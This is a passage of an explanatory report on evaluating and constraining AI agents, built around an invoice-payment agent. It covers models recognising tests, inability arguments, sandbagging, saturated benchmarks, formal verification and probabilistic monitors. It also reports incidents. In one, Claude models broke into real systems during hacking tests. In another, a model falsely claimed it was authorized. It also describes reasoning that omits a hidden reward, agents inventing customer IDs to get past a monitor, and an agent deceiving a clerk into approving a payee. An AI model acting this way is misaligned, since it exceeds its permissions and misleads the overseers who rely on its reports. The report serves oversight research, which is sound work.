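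The trials may also be less independent than they look. If the 600 invoices came from 30 suppliers, 20 from each, and the agent's success depends almost entirely on the supplier's format, the company has effectively run about 30 trials. The upper limit is then closer to 10% than 0.5%, at least for invoices from new suppliers.

Fraud makes the problem worse because a thief chooses the inputs. An email that would trick the agent poses little danger if it turns up at random once in 10,000 cases, but a thief who discovers it can send it every day. Past invoices also can't be used to estimate how often attacks that nobody has invented yet will occur. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could keep measuring while the system is in use and revise the forecast as the queries change. That would help with gradual changes, but less with a new trick that succeeds on the first day.

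The company can narrow the gap by running the agent on new invoices as they arrive, while a clerk makes the actual payments. The agent is then tested on real invoices until it takes over. The test might still differ from real use if the agent can tell that its payments are not real.

### Models that register a test

If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results don't reliably predict how it will behave in use. Developers used to look for signs of this recognition mainly in a model's writing, since models sometimes remark that a scenario looks artificial. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for unwritten signs with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. They translated the activity at 50 random points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's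 responses and had another model check the translations for references to a test. A single reference was enough to flag the whole response.

They did this for 16 sets of tests, seven of the model's conduct and nine of its ability. The tool flagged more than 5% of responses in ten of the sets, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives some of the individual rates. The tool flagged 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, and 16% of responses in a test of whether the model would destroy files or do similar damage while programming. It flagged less than 1% of real conversations on the company's website, from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

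The comparison between tests and real use is more reliable than any single percentage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% does not mean that the model took 20% of the cases for tests. The translations contain some false statements, and the rule of flagging a response on one reference out of 50 is arbitrary. The tool flagged two of 50 real programming sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests, and the researchers treat this 4% as a rough level of noise. The tool can also miss cases. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, it found fewer signs that the model suspected a test than appeared in the model's own written remarks.

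Two further experiments suggest that the tool detects something real. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate of flagged responses rose or fell accordingly. When they had the questions rewritten to look more like ordinary requests, the rate fell or stayed level in all eleven question sets, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

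None of this shows how much the model's behaviour changes when it detects a test. The invoice agent might pay the same way whether or not it detects one. The company's developer could compare failure rates between flagged and unflagged runs, but the tool may have missed some runs it should have flagged. Making the tests realistic is a better precaution, and it is easy when the company has years of genuine invoices to use.

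A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests of their hacking ability. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the people running the tests had made a configuration mistake that left the models connected to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The incidents show that testing an agent involves actions that someone has to authorise, and that a limit the testers only describe to the model may not exist. If the company's developer mistakenly connects a "test" payment tool to the real bank, the agent's payments will be real.

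### The inability argument

Testers often want to know what a system can do at its best, as well as what it usually does. Developers use the answer in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One common form is the inability argument, which holds that a system cannot cause a certain harm because it is not capable enough. It has four premises:

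1. The system can cause the harm only if it can do a certain task.
2. Any system that can do the task would pass a certain test.
3. The system fails the test, although the testers have done all they can to help it pass.
4. The system will be no more capable in use than it was in the test.

If all four premises are true, the system can't cause the harm. The argument doesn't depend on a distribution of situations, or on any premise about the system's goals or the quality of its training. This makes it attractive when nobody knows how to check the goals or the training. Its weakness is that tests directly support only part of the third premise, namely that the system failed.

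Tests could wrongly suggest that the invoice agent cannot get a false payee onto the approved list. The testers may have assumed that it would have to break into the file that holds the list, when it might also be able to persuade a clerk by email to add the name. The test may also have been harder than the real task. If the agent fails to get past stronger security than the company uses, that is weak evidence that it would fail against the company's own. Even a sound result may no longer hold if the company later gives the agent a new tool, more time or a better model.

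The third premise is often the hardest to establish. A language model's performance depends on the wording of the request, the tools it has, how long it can work and how many attempts it gets. In a process called elicitation, testers therefore try many prompts, supply better tools, and sometimes train the model further on the task. A system might also fail on purpose, and its failures would then not show the limits of its ability.

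A test with few attempts can easily understate an agent's ability. Suppose the agent could alter the payee list on 2% of attempts. There is a 67% chance that 20 attempts would all fail, so the testers would probably report that the agent could not alter the list. Over 200 attempts, it would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. By the same calculation as for the rule of three, 20 failures in a row show only that the success rate is below about 14%.

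Which of the measures in *Humanity's First Exam* a company should use depends on whether the agent is supposed to do the task. If it is, as with paying the right supplier, the company needs it to succeed every time and should look at the probability that all of *k* tries succeed. For a task the agent must never do, one success may be enough to cause the harm, so the company should look at the probability that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. A model that scores badly on the first measure can score close to 100% on the second, so a model's unreliability at a harmful task offers little protection.

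A deliberate search for the forbidden behaviour can do better than random attempts, but Jones and colleagues point out that it can mislead in both directions. It may find a prompt so peculiar that nobody would ever send it, or it may focus on the wrong kind of attack and miss one that works. An overseer who hears that "extensive testing" found nothing should ask how many attempts the testers made and what help they gave the system.

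### How much inability supports current judgements of risk

Anthropic relies partly on claims of this kind. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that misalignment in the company's models, meaning goals or conduct that their developers did not intend, would lead to a catastrophe. The argument has eight main claims. The first is about ability, and states that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several others concern how the models are inclined to behave and whether safeguards would contain the harm. The report lists limitations, including that the models' covert capabilities may be stronger than the company believes, that capabilities may change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The first limitation casts doubt on the third premise of an inability argument, and the second casts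 doubt on the fourth.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI agents. Their best guess, published in October, was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also came to think, from examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

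The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did no testing of their own for it. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during its checks. An overseer is still in an awkward position. Two organisations agreed that the risk was low, but the reason that persuaded the outside reviewers is the one most likely to stop being true, because developers are working to make the models more capable.

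### Bounds that expire

A test shows an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some of the tasks. If it passes them all, the result shows that the model is at least that capable, but not how much more it can do. Testers call such a test saturated. They then need harder tasks, which take people longer to write and check.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, before its release. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on its capabilities. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, so METR concluded that the tasks could not provide an upper limit. It still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the model's misreading of instructions on difficult tasks, its poor choices about what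 to measure in an open-ended task, the general trend in capabilities, and a little further information from Anthropic. The judgement may be sensible, but it is an expert prediction with much less evidence behind it than if the model had failed the tasks.

By September, outside testing played a smaller part in the assessment. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. An overseer who uses this assessment is relying largely on the developer's honesty and competence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that the company's best task-based tests of whether models can automate research had also saturated.

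METR's conclusions about risk became less reassuring during the year. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, "or a less capable Anthropic model", automating research in any field. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, this time from the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The May conclusion remains true of Opus 4.6 but doesn't apply to the models that people now want to authorize.

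In the May review, METR thought that Anthropic's report did not contain enough evidence for its conclusion, and relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Millions of users make far more attempts than any team of testers, so their failure to find an ability is strong evidence that the model lacks it. But this evidence arrives only after the decision to release the model, and it depends on users noticing and reporting what they find.

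The faster models improve, the sooner a test showing that they cannot do something goes out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, a safety margin that would once have lasted a year might now last six months. Outsiders can check only part of the basis for the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can confidently put a bound on the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months, and that no settled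 methods exist for measuring it.

One remedy is to state in advance which later models a conclusion covers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. An overseer can then see when a model falls outside that scope and needs a new assessment.

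The same applies to the company with the invoice agent, though the stakes are much smaller. If its supplier replaces the underlying model every three months, the agent makes only about 600 payments with each version, so live use alone can never bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 0.5%, even if the company goes years without a mistake. The developer can do better by running each new model on old invoices before it goes into service, and by repeating the attempts to make it alter the payee list. Some of those invoices must be withheld from the developer, because they no longer represent future invoices if the developer adjusts the agent until it passes all of them. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for a similar reason.

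## Proving what a system cannot do

A limit enforced by software still applies when the model changes, while a test result may not. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, can prove that the software enforces the limit.

### Specification, model and proof

Formal verification starts from a specification, an exact statement of what a system may or may not do. Engineers then describe the system mathematically and prove that this description, or model, meets the specification on every input. A computer checks each step of the proof.

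Consider the program that passes the invoice agent's payment orders to the bank. Let *d* be the total, in euros, that it has sent so far today. When the agent asks to pay an amount *m* to a payee *p*, the program sends the order only if

*p* is on the approved list, 0 < *m* ≤ 5,000 and *d* + *m* ≤ 40,000.

The program pays a request for *m* only if *d*, the total paid so far that day, plus *m* is at most 40,000. It then adds *m* to *d*. Otherwise it refuses, and *d* stays the same. The specification is that *d* never exceeds 40,000. This is true at the start of the day, when *d* is zero. If it is true when a request arrives, it is still true afterwards, because a refusal leaves *d* unchanged and a payment raises it to *d* + *m*, which the program has just checked. So no sequence of requests can take the total above 40,000. This argument covers all of the roughly two trillion combinations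 of permitted amounts and totals, counted in cents.

Programmers can write a program and its specification in a language such as Dafny, which comes with a verifier. The verifier turns both into logical formulas and looks for values that would break the specification. If it proves that none exist, the program meets its specification.

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may omit something important. A program that refuses every payment also keeps *d* below 40,000. If the programmer had left out the condition 0 < *m*, the agent could ask to pay −5,000 euros. If the bank ignored that order but the program still lowered *d* by 5,000, the agent could keep alternating real payments with negative ones. The proof would still be valid, since *d* would never exceed 40,000, but the company could lose any amount.

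### Why a large network's behaviour is out of reach

A neural network is also a program. It turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic, so in principle the same methods apply. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the task as proving that

for every *x* in *X*, ψ(*f*(*x*)) holds,

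where *f* is the network, *X* a set of inputs and ψ the required property. Researchers have mostly studied image classifiers, which should give the same label to a picture and to every slightly altered copy of it.

One method that takes little compute calculates a range that includes every value each layer can produce. These ranges are often too wide, as an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows. Two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds these results. The sum is 2*x*₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. A method that tracks only the ranges gives −4 to 4, because it doesn't account for the two results depending on the same inputs. Over many layers, such errors build up until the ranges are too wide to show whether the property holds.

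A complete method always reaches an answer if it has enough time, but it may have to split the problem into a huge number of cases. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit gives two cases, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good tools avoid checking most of these cases, but the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

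Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on an annual contest between such tools, that neural network verification "remains an open problem". The largest network in this year's contest, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Some of its tasks concern changes to only a few pixels. The contest also includes two small vision transformers, which have the same basic design as a language model. Their designers limited them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters because transformers are so hard to verify. Gemma-3-27B, the language model that misread code because of misleading names, has about 27 billion parameters.

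Language models also accept far more varied inputs. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 200 fragments, about the length of a short email. A verifier that can only feed texts to the model and look at the answers might have to try them all. Agarwal and colleagues propose replacing the model with a simpler machine that mathematicians know how to analyse, but so far their construction starts from a single-layer transformer.

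*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives an idea of what is possible today. It verifies one skill, closing quotation marks, at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The proof covers a component that the researchers built, not the model's own mechanism, and it holds only for a declared set of prompts. The researchers also found a prompt outside that set on which the component fails.

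### Proofs about the surrounding software

An agent works out its steps as it goes, but Foster (2026) observes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that it stays within the actions, interfaces and permissions its software provides. That software is ordinary code, which engineers know how to verify. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, suggests treating the language model as an untrusted source of proposals and verifying the program that carries them out. It says the main difficulty will be the number of states such a program can reach over a long task.

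Verified software has a good record in other fields. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* cites HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its verified components, such as the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing such proofs has historically grown steeply with the size of the system.

Some checks are already quick for agents that follow a fixed workflow. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a tool called AgentProof that examines a workflow before it runs. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about where a person must give approval. The tool takes less than a second for workflows with up to 5,000 steps, but it can't check a plan that the agent invents as it goes.

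### Containment verification step by step

Moon and Varshney avoid this limitation by proving something about every action an agent could request, so they don't need a plan in advance. They verify what they call the containment layer, the software through which the agent acts.

The Dafny program represents the AI as a procedure with no body, and the proof has to hold for every value that procedure might return. The value must belong to a declared type, which lists the forms an action can take. The invoice agent might have four: reading a document, paying an amount to a payee for a given invoice, asking the clerk a question, and stopping. The model can output anything, but only an action in one of these forms reaches the verified program. Keeping the list short makes the guarantee stronger. If one of the actions were "run any command", the proof would have to allow for everything a command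 can do, and the payment limit would offer very little protection.

The boundary policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on the state before a step, the requested action, the external event and the state afterwards. For the invoice agent, it might be that if *e* is a bank order for amount *m* to payee *p*, then

*p* is on the list in *s*, 0 < *m* ≤ 5,000, and *d*(*s*′) = *d*(*s*) + *m* ≤ 40,000.

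If the program refuses an action, the resulting event has no effect. The policy therefore restricts what leaves the program, not just what it writes in its log.

For a program of a few lines, engineers could prove this directly. Real payment software also has queues, database records and error handling. Moon and Varshney therefore use an abstract model *M*, which is simple enough to prove safe, and a concrete model *I*, which describes how the software operates. They link the two by stating which states and events correspond. In the invoice case, the total *d* in *M* might correspond to the sum of today's rows in a payment table in *I*. The concrete model "refines" the abstract one if it meets three conditions:

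1. The starting states of *I* and *M* correspond. Here the table is empty and *d* is zero.
2. Whenever *I* takes a step in response to an action, *M* can take a step in response to the same action, and the new states and the events correspond.
3. Whenever the step in *M* satisfies its policy, the corresponding step in *I* satisfies its own.

The soundness theorem is that if *M* satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions, and *I* refines *M*, then every step of *I* satisfies its policy, whatever AI chooses the actions. To prove this, we take any AI and any run of *I*. The two models start in corresponding states, so applying the second condition once for each step produces a run of *M* with the same actions. That run is safe because *M* is safe for every sequence of actions, however the AI chose them. By the third condition, each step of *I* is therefore safe too.

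The second condition would expose the kind of mistake that makes the invoice agent pay a supplier twice. Suppose the bank fails to confirm an order, and the software sends it again without adding a row to the table. Two orders have gone out, but the total has risen only once. No step in *M* corresponds to the second order, so Dafny would reject the proof until the programmers fixed the software.

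### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem covers events in a model. To connect those events to real effects such as payments, Moon and Varshney assume "effect exclusivity", meaning that every external effect the agent can have passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as an event. If a software library below the level that *I* describes repeats the order, the supplier will be paid twice even though the proof succeeds.

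A proof's trusted base is everything the proof assumes, which people must therefore check in some other way. In Moon and Varshney's work, the trusted base consists of the policy, the correspondence between the two models, effect exclusivity, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and a small piece of code that passes the AI's actions to the verified program. It does not include the AI model, its prompts or its training. For the invoice agent, the trusted base would also include the payee list and the clock that determines when a new day begins.

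The concrete model leaves out some features of running software, such as timing, hardware faults and overlapping operations. Suppose the agent has paid out 36,000 euros today and sends two requests for 4,000 at the same time. If the software handles them in parallel, each check may find a total of 36,000, and both payments may go out, bringing the total to 44,000. The company can prevent this by handling requests one at a time, but the proof doesn't establish that it does. Moon and Varshney recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage if something bypasses the verified program.

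Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a minimal framework for building agents. They proved that an agent built on it can read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program. However, the interface had only four kinds of action, and they have yet to show that the method works for larger frameworks with dozens.

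### The worst case for the invoice agent

Once the daily limit is proved, the agent can send at most 200,000 euros to the wrong place between account checks, even if a thief controls every request the model makes.

This figure assumes that the agent can spend its daily limit of 40,000 euros only five times between two checks. If it can also pay at weekends, it can spend the limit seven times, and the worst case is 280,000 euros. If the accountant checks at noon, the agent could spend a full day's limit that afternoon and another on the morning of the next check, for a total of six limits, or 240,000 euros. The worst case is 200,000 euros only if the policy forbids weekend payments and the accountant checks after the day's last payment.

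The company normally pays about 100,000 euros in five working days, so the worst case is twice its ordinary spending. A daily limit of 25,000 would reduce the worst case to 125,000, but some invoices would have to wait on busy days. Checking the accounts every evening would reduce it to 40,000 without delaying anything, but the accountant would have more work.

The proof can't stop the agent from paying a fraudulent invoice in an approved payee's name. Suppose a dishonest supplier on the list bills the company 4,900 euros for goods it never delivered. The payee is on the list, the amount is under the limit, and the day's total is low, so the payment satisfies the policy, which has no term for whether the company owes the money.

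Engineers can narrow this gap by adding to the policy. It could require the invoice number to match an open order in the company's records and limit the total paid against each order. A supplier could then no longer bill for goods that nobody ordered, and the agent could no longer split a large bill to get around its limit. The number must come from the company's own records, since otherwise the agent could invent a new one for each payment. Every such rule also enlarges the trusted base. The order records now have to be correct, and the proof still can't establish that the goods arrived.

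### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about a system's effects on the world as well as about its outputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building AI systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a sound limit on the probability of a violation, and anyone can audit the result.

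Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for the most dangerous systems. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but now fewer than 0.4% fail per decade. They attribute the improvement to a deeper theory of engineering.

The world model allows a specification to mention outcomes. To prove that the invoice agent pays only what the company owes, the verifier would need a description of suppliers, deliveries and fraud. Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is necessary. The levels in between include simulators that nobody can inspect, causal models that experts have fully audited, and models that follow provably from the laws of physics.

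An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, for example, a property that someone has proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.1% per payment, this gives about 82% for a month of 200 payments but only 9% for a year, so even an error rate that looks small leaves the guarantee almost worthless within a year. They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must predict the world well, so adequate models must be possible. This doesn't follow as directly as they suggest, since people may not be able to read or check a model inside an AI system. It is harder to dismiss their last reply, that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world and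 a written model at least lets others examine them.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this research since 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, originally under Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann, who now directs the programme, says timely international agreement on such a gatekeeper has become less likely. Under its revised plan of May 2026, the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

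ARIA has also moved £18 million away from training specialised AI and into open tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved so fast that it would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and similar infrastructure. This is closer to containment verification than to the original vision, because engineers don't need to model society to specify which data may pass through a firewall.

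### Provable limits on probability

Many useful rules depend on a judgement that software sometimes gets wrong, such as whether a document is confidential or an invoice is genuine. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) proves upper limits on the probability that an agent breaks such a rule.

In one of their examples, an agent may not send confidential information to an outside service. It wants to send a request based on two earlier messages, and a classifier gives them probabilities of 45% and 25% of being confidential. A simple monitor that blocks anything above 50% would examine each message separately and let both through. If the two judgements are independent, however, the probability that at least one message is confidential is

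1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 59%.

Without independence it could be as high as 45% + 25% = 70%. A monitor that uses this upper limit will block the request.

For a long series of actions, calculating the exact highest possible risk takes too long because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that is never lower than the exact answer. If the approximate risk is under the permitted threshold, so is the exact risk. Because the approximation can overestimate the risk, the monitor will sometimes block a harmless action.

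The company could use such a limit for forged invoices. Suppose a detector catches all 600 forgeries in a test. By the rule of three, it misses at most 0.5% of forgeries. If a thief sends 40 forged invoices, the probability that at least one gets past the detector is at most 40 × 0.5% = 20%, even if the misses are correlated.

This limit is weaker than the payment limit. It relies on a statistical estimate, so it holds only if real forgeries resemble those in the test. Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot affect how often the detector fails, and leave checking this assumption outside the scope of their paper. A thief who discovers a kind of forgery that the detector always misses will send 40 of that kind, and the 20% figure will no longer apply.

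### Getting the specification right

Computers are getting better at finding proofs, but a person still has to decide what to prove. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as verification grows, and the programme is funding tools that help people examine them.

People usually state their requirements in ordinary language, which a person or a program must translate into a formal specification. "Never pay a supplier more than 5,000 euros without approval" could refer to each payment, each invoice or all payments to that supplier together. If the translator picks the first reading and the finance director meant the second, the verifier will approve an agent that splits a large invoice into payments below the limit. The director would have been safer with no proof, because people tend to stop checking once they have one.

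Dantas and colleagues call this translation the bottleneck of the field. They cite a benchmark in which language models translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal language. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced valid statements 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model trained specially for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. A checker that checks only form would therefore have passed nearly all of GPT-4o's translations, including most of the wrong ones.

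The survey rates the evidence for these figures "Very Low", the lowest grade on a four-step scale borrowed from medicine. This means the true values are likely to differ substantially from the reported ones. The figures come from a single benchmark in a narrow field, and newer models may well do better. The survey gives the same grade to seven of its nine main claims. Its coverage is also incomplete, since a repeat search in September found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed.

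Some proofs assume that a system correctly translates natural language into formal statements. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a system in which an automatic solver checks an agent's actions against security rules. Its security proof assumes that the system translates the agent's intentions faithfully, which the paper acknowledges is still a research problem.

Moon and Varshney found a subtler failure in their own experiments. They had a language model write the specification for an agent that reads documents from an approved list. Their template had a field for tool calls but none for documents. When the model had the agent's code, it left the tool-call field empty, so the rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was true only because no calls were recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of Moon and Varshney's quality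 checks, although nothing restricted which documents the agent read. When the model did not have the code, it used the tool-call field to stand for documents, and the rule restricted the agent to approved documents as intended.

A short specification is the best protection against such errors. The invoice agent's payment policy is three lines long. The finance director and a programmer can check it together in an afternoon against cases such as negative amounts, weekends and split bills, which they couldn't do with a formal definition of fraud.

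### What blocking costs

Blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't ensure that it does its job. Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents that carry out transactions for users under written rules. A monitor blocked up to 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents looked for another, often making up a customer's identification number to get past a check. The survey calls the gap the "verifier tax".

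The low figure also counts tasks that the agents never finished, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the tasks ended in harm. The survey again grades the evidence "Very Low". No other team has repeated the study, which covered one kind of task and two fairly small open models and gave no margin of error. Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that agents may cope badly with refusals because they rarely met any in training.

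The effect on task completion may depend on how the software intervenes. Agent-C, another system in the survey, makes the model produce a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks completed from 66.1% to 70.6%. These results come from retail and airline tasks with well-defined rules, and the survey gives a rating of "Very Low" to its general claim that such systems achieve full compliance.

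A verified payment limit would block every order that breaks it, no matter how often the invoice agent tried again. But the agent might still waste the day trying. If the software rejects a payment of 7,000 euros without further explanation, the agent may split the bill or try other invoice numbers while the other suppliers wait. The software could pass the invoice to the clerk instead, which keeps the limit just as strict and gets the supplier paid.

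### Harms that no typed rule captures

Moon and Varshney's method covers only properties that can be expressed in software in terms of actions, events and states. They exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation, which depend on what a text means. When the invoice agent asks the clerk a question, a policy can fix who receives the message, how long it is and how many the agent may send in a day, but it can't require the message to be true.

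Dalrymple and colleagues face the same difficulty with a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Their alternative is to forbid advice that the system itself believes is harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read the system's beliefs. A simpler measure, such as a list of banned words, might work well in ordinary use but fail when a capable system finds harmful advice that avoids those words.

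Deception can also weaken a bound without breaking it. Suppose the agent, or a thief who controls it, tells the clerk in writing that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the clerk adds the new account to the approved list. Payments to that account then satisfy the policy, so the rule about payees only restricts payments to accounts the clerk can be persuaded to approve. The limits on amounts still hold, so the loss between two checks can't exceed 200,000 euros.

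The company can make such a deception harder by limiting what the agent can write. It could replace the free-text question with a form in which the agent names an invoice and the software fills in the supplier, the amount and the account number from the company's records. The clerk would then see facts that the agent can't alter, though the agent could still choose which invoices to raise and when. A clerk who wants to know why the agent raised an invoice would have to let it write an explanation, and no typed rule can guarantee that the explanation is true.

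## Explaining why a system acted

Suppose the invoice agent pays 4,800 euros to Hanson Print for leaflets supplied by Hansen Print. Both suppliers are on the approved list, so the payment was within the agent's limits. The finance director wants to know why the agent chose the wrong supplier, because the answer affects whether the agent should keep its permission. The company can check its logs, read what the model wrote while it worked, question the model, examine its internal activity, or change something and run the case again. These methods differ in what they can establish, and their results sometimes conflict.

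### Logs

The software around the model keeps a log of events, such as the text the model received, each tool call, each result and the time. The log shows where a mistake entered the system. For example, an order to the bank might name Hanson when it should have named Hansen. If the model's tool call also named Hanson, the model made the wrong choice, though the log can't show why. If the tool call named Hansen, the fault lies in the software, and studying the model would waste time.

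A complete log also makes the other methods possible, since nobody can rerun a case without the exact text and the same version of the model. This makes a log worth keeping even where the law doesn't require one.

At a large developer, finding the relevant log can be difficult. Anthropic first used an AI agent to look for break-ins by its models during hacking tests. The agent searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access and contained one of the four known incidents. A later search filtered 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review.

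Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, which had little effect on the outside world. In one group, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A log can prove that Claude submitted the form, but an overseer needs other evidence to tell whether it misread its instructions or disregarded them.

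### The model's own account

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. It is quick to read and may point to a cause that nobody had suspected. If the invoice agent wrote "Hanson Print matches the name on the invoice", the developer would have a good first hypothesis. But a model can leave out something that influenced it, or write down a reason that did not affect what it did.

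Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a small example of such an omission. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, it always gave one. When they added a formula to its instructions that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. The effect depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce on the public version of the service.

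*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports growing concern that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their decisions.

A developer can also question the model, usually by cutting the transcript, inserting a question and letting the model answer. The developer can do this hundreds of times and at any point in the run, which nobody could do with a human employee. However, the wording of the question affects the answer. Anthropic found that models often answered a general question such as "What's going on?" differently from a direct question about whether they were connected to the real internet.

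In one of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company's system. When investigators asked whether it was authorized, it said yes in 75% of samples. When they then asked who had authorized it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The later answer is correct about the permission, but it doesn't explain why the model broke in. The model may have worked out that it lacked permission only because it was asked.

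### Changing something and running it again

An experiment is the most direct way to test a claim about causes. The developer cuts off the transcript just before the action, edits it, and lets the model continue from there many times. Suppose the invoice agent picks Hanson in 34 of 40 unedited reruns, in 33 of 40 when the developer changes the amount, and in only 2 of 40 when the developer adds a supplier number to the invoice. The missing number helps explain the mistake, and the amount does not.

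Anthropic points out two weaknesses of this method. An edited transcript may differ from the real situation in ways that affect the model. It also contains everything the model did before the cut, so the model may simply continue what it had already started.

Reruns can also show that an action was largely a matter of chance. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model attacked outside systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns, and never when the company name was made up. The real name therefore made the model more likely to stop, but it would usually have carried on anyway.

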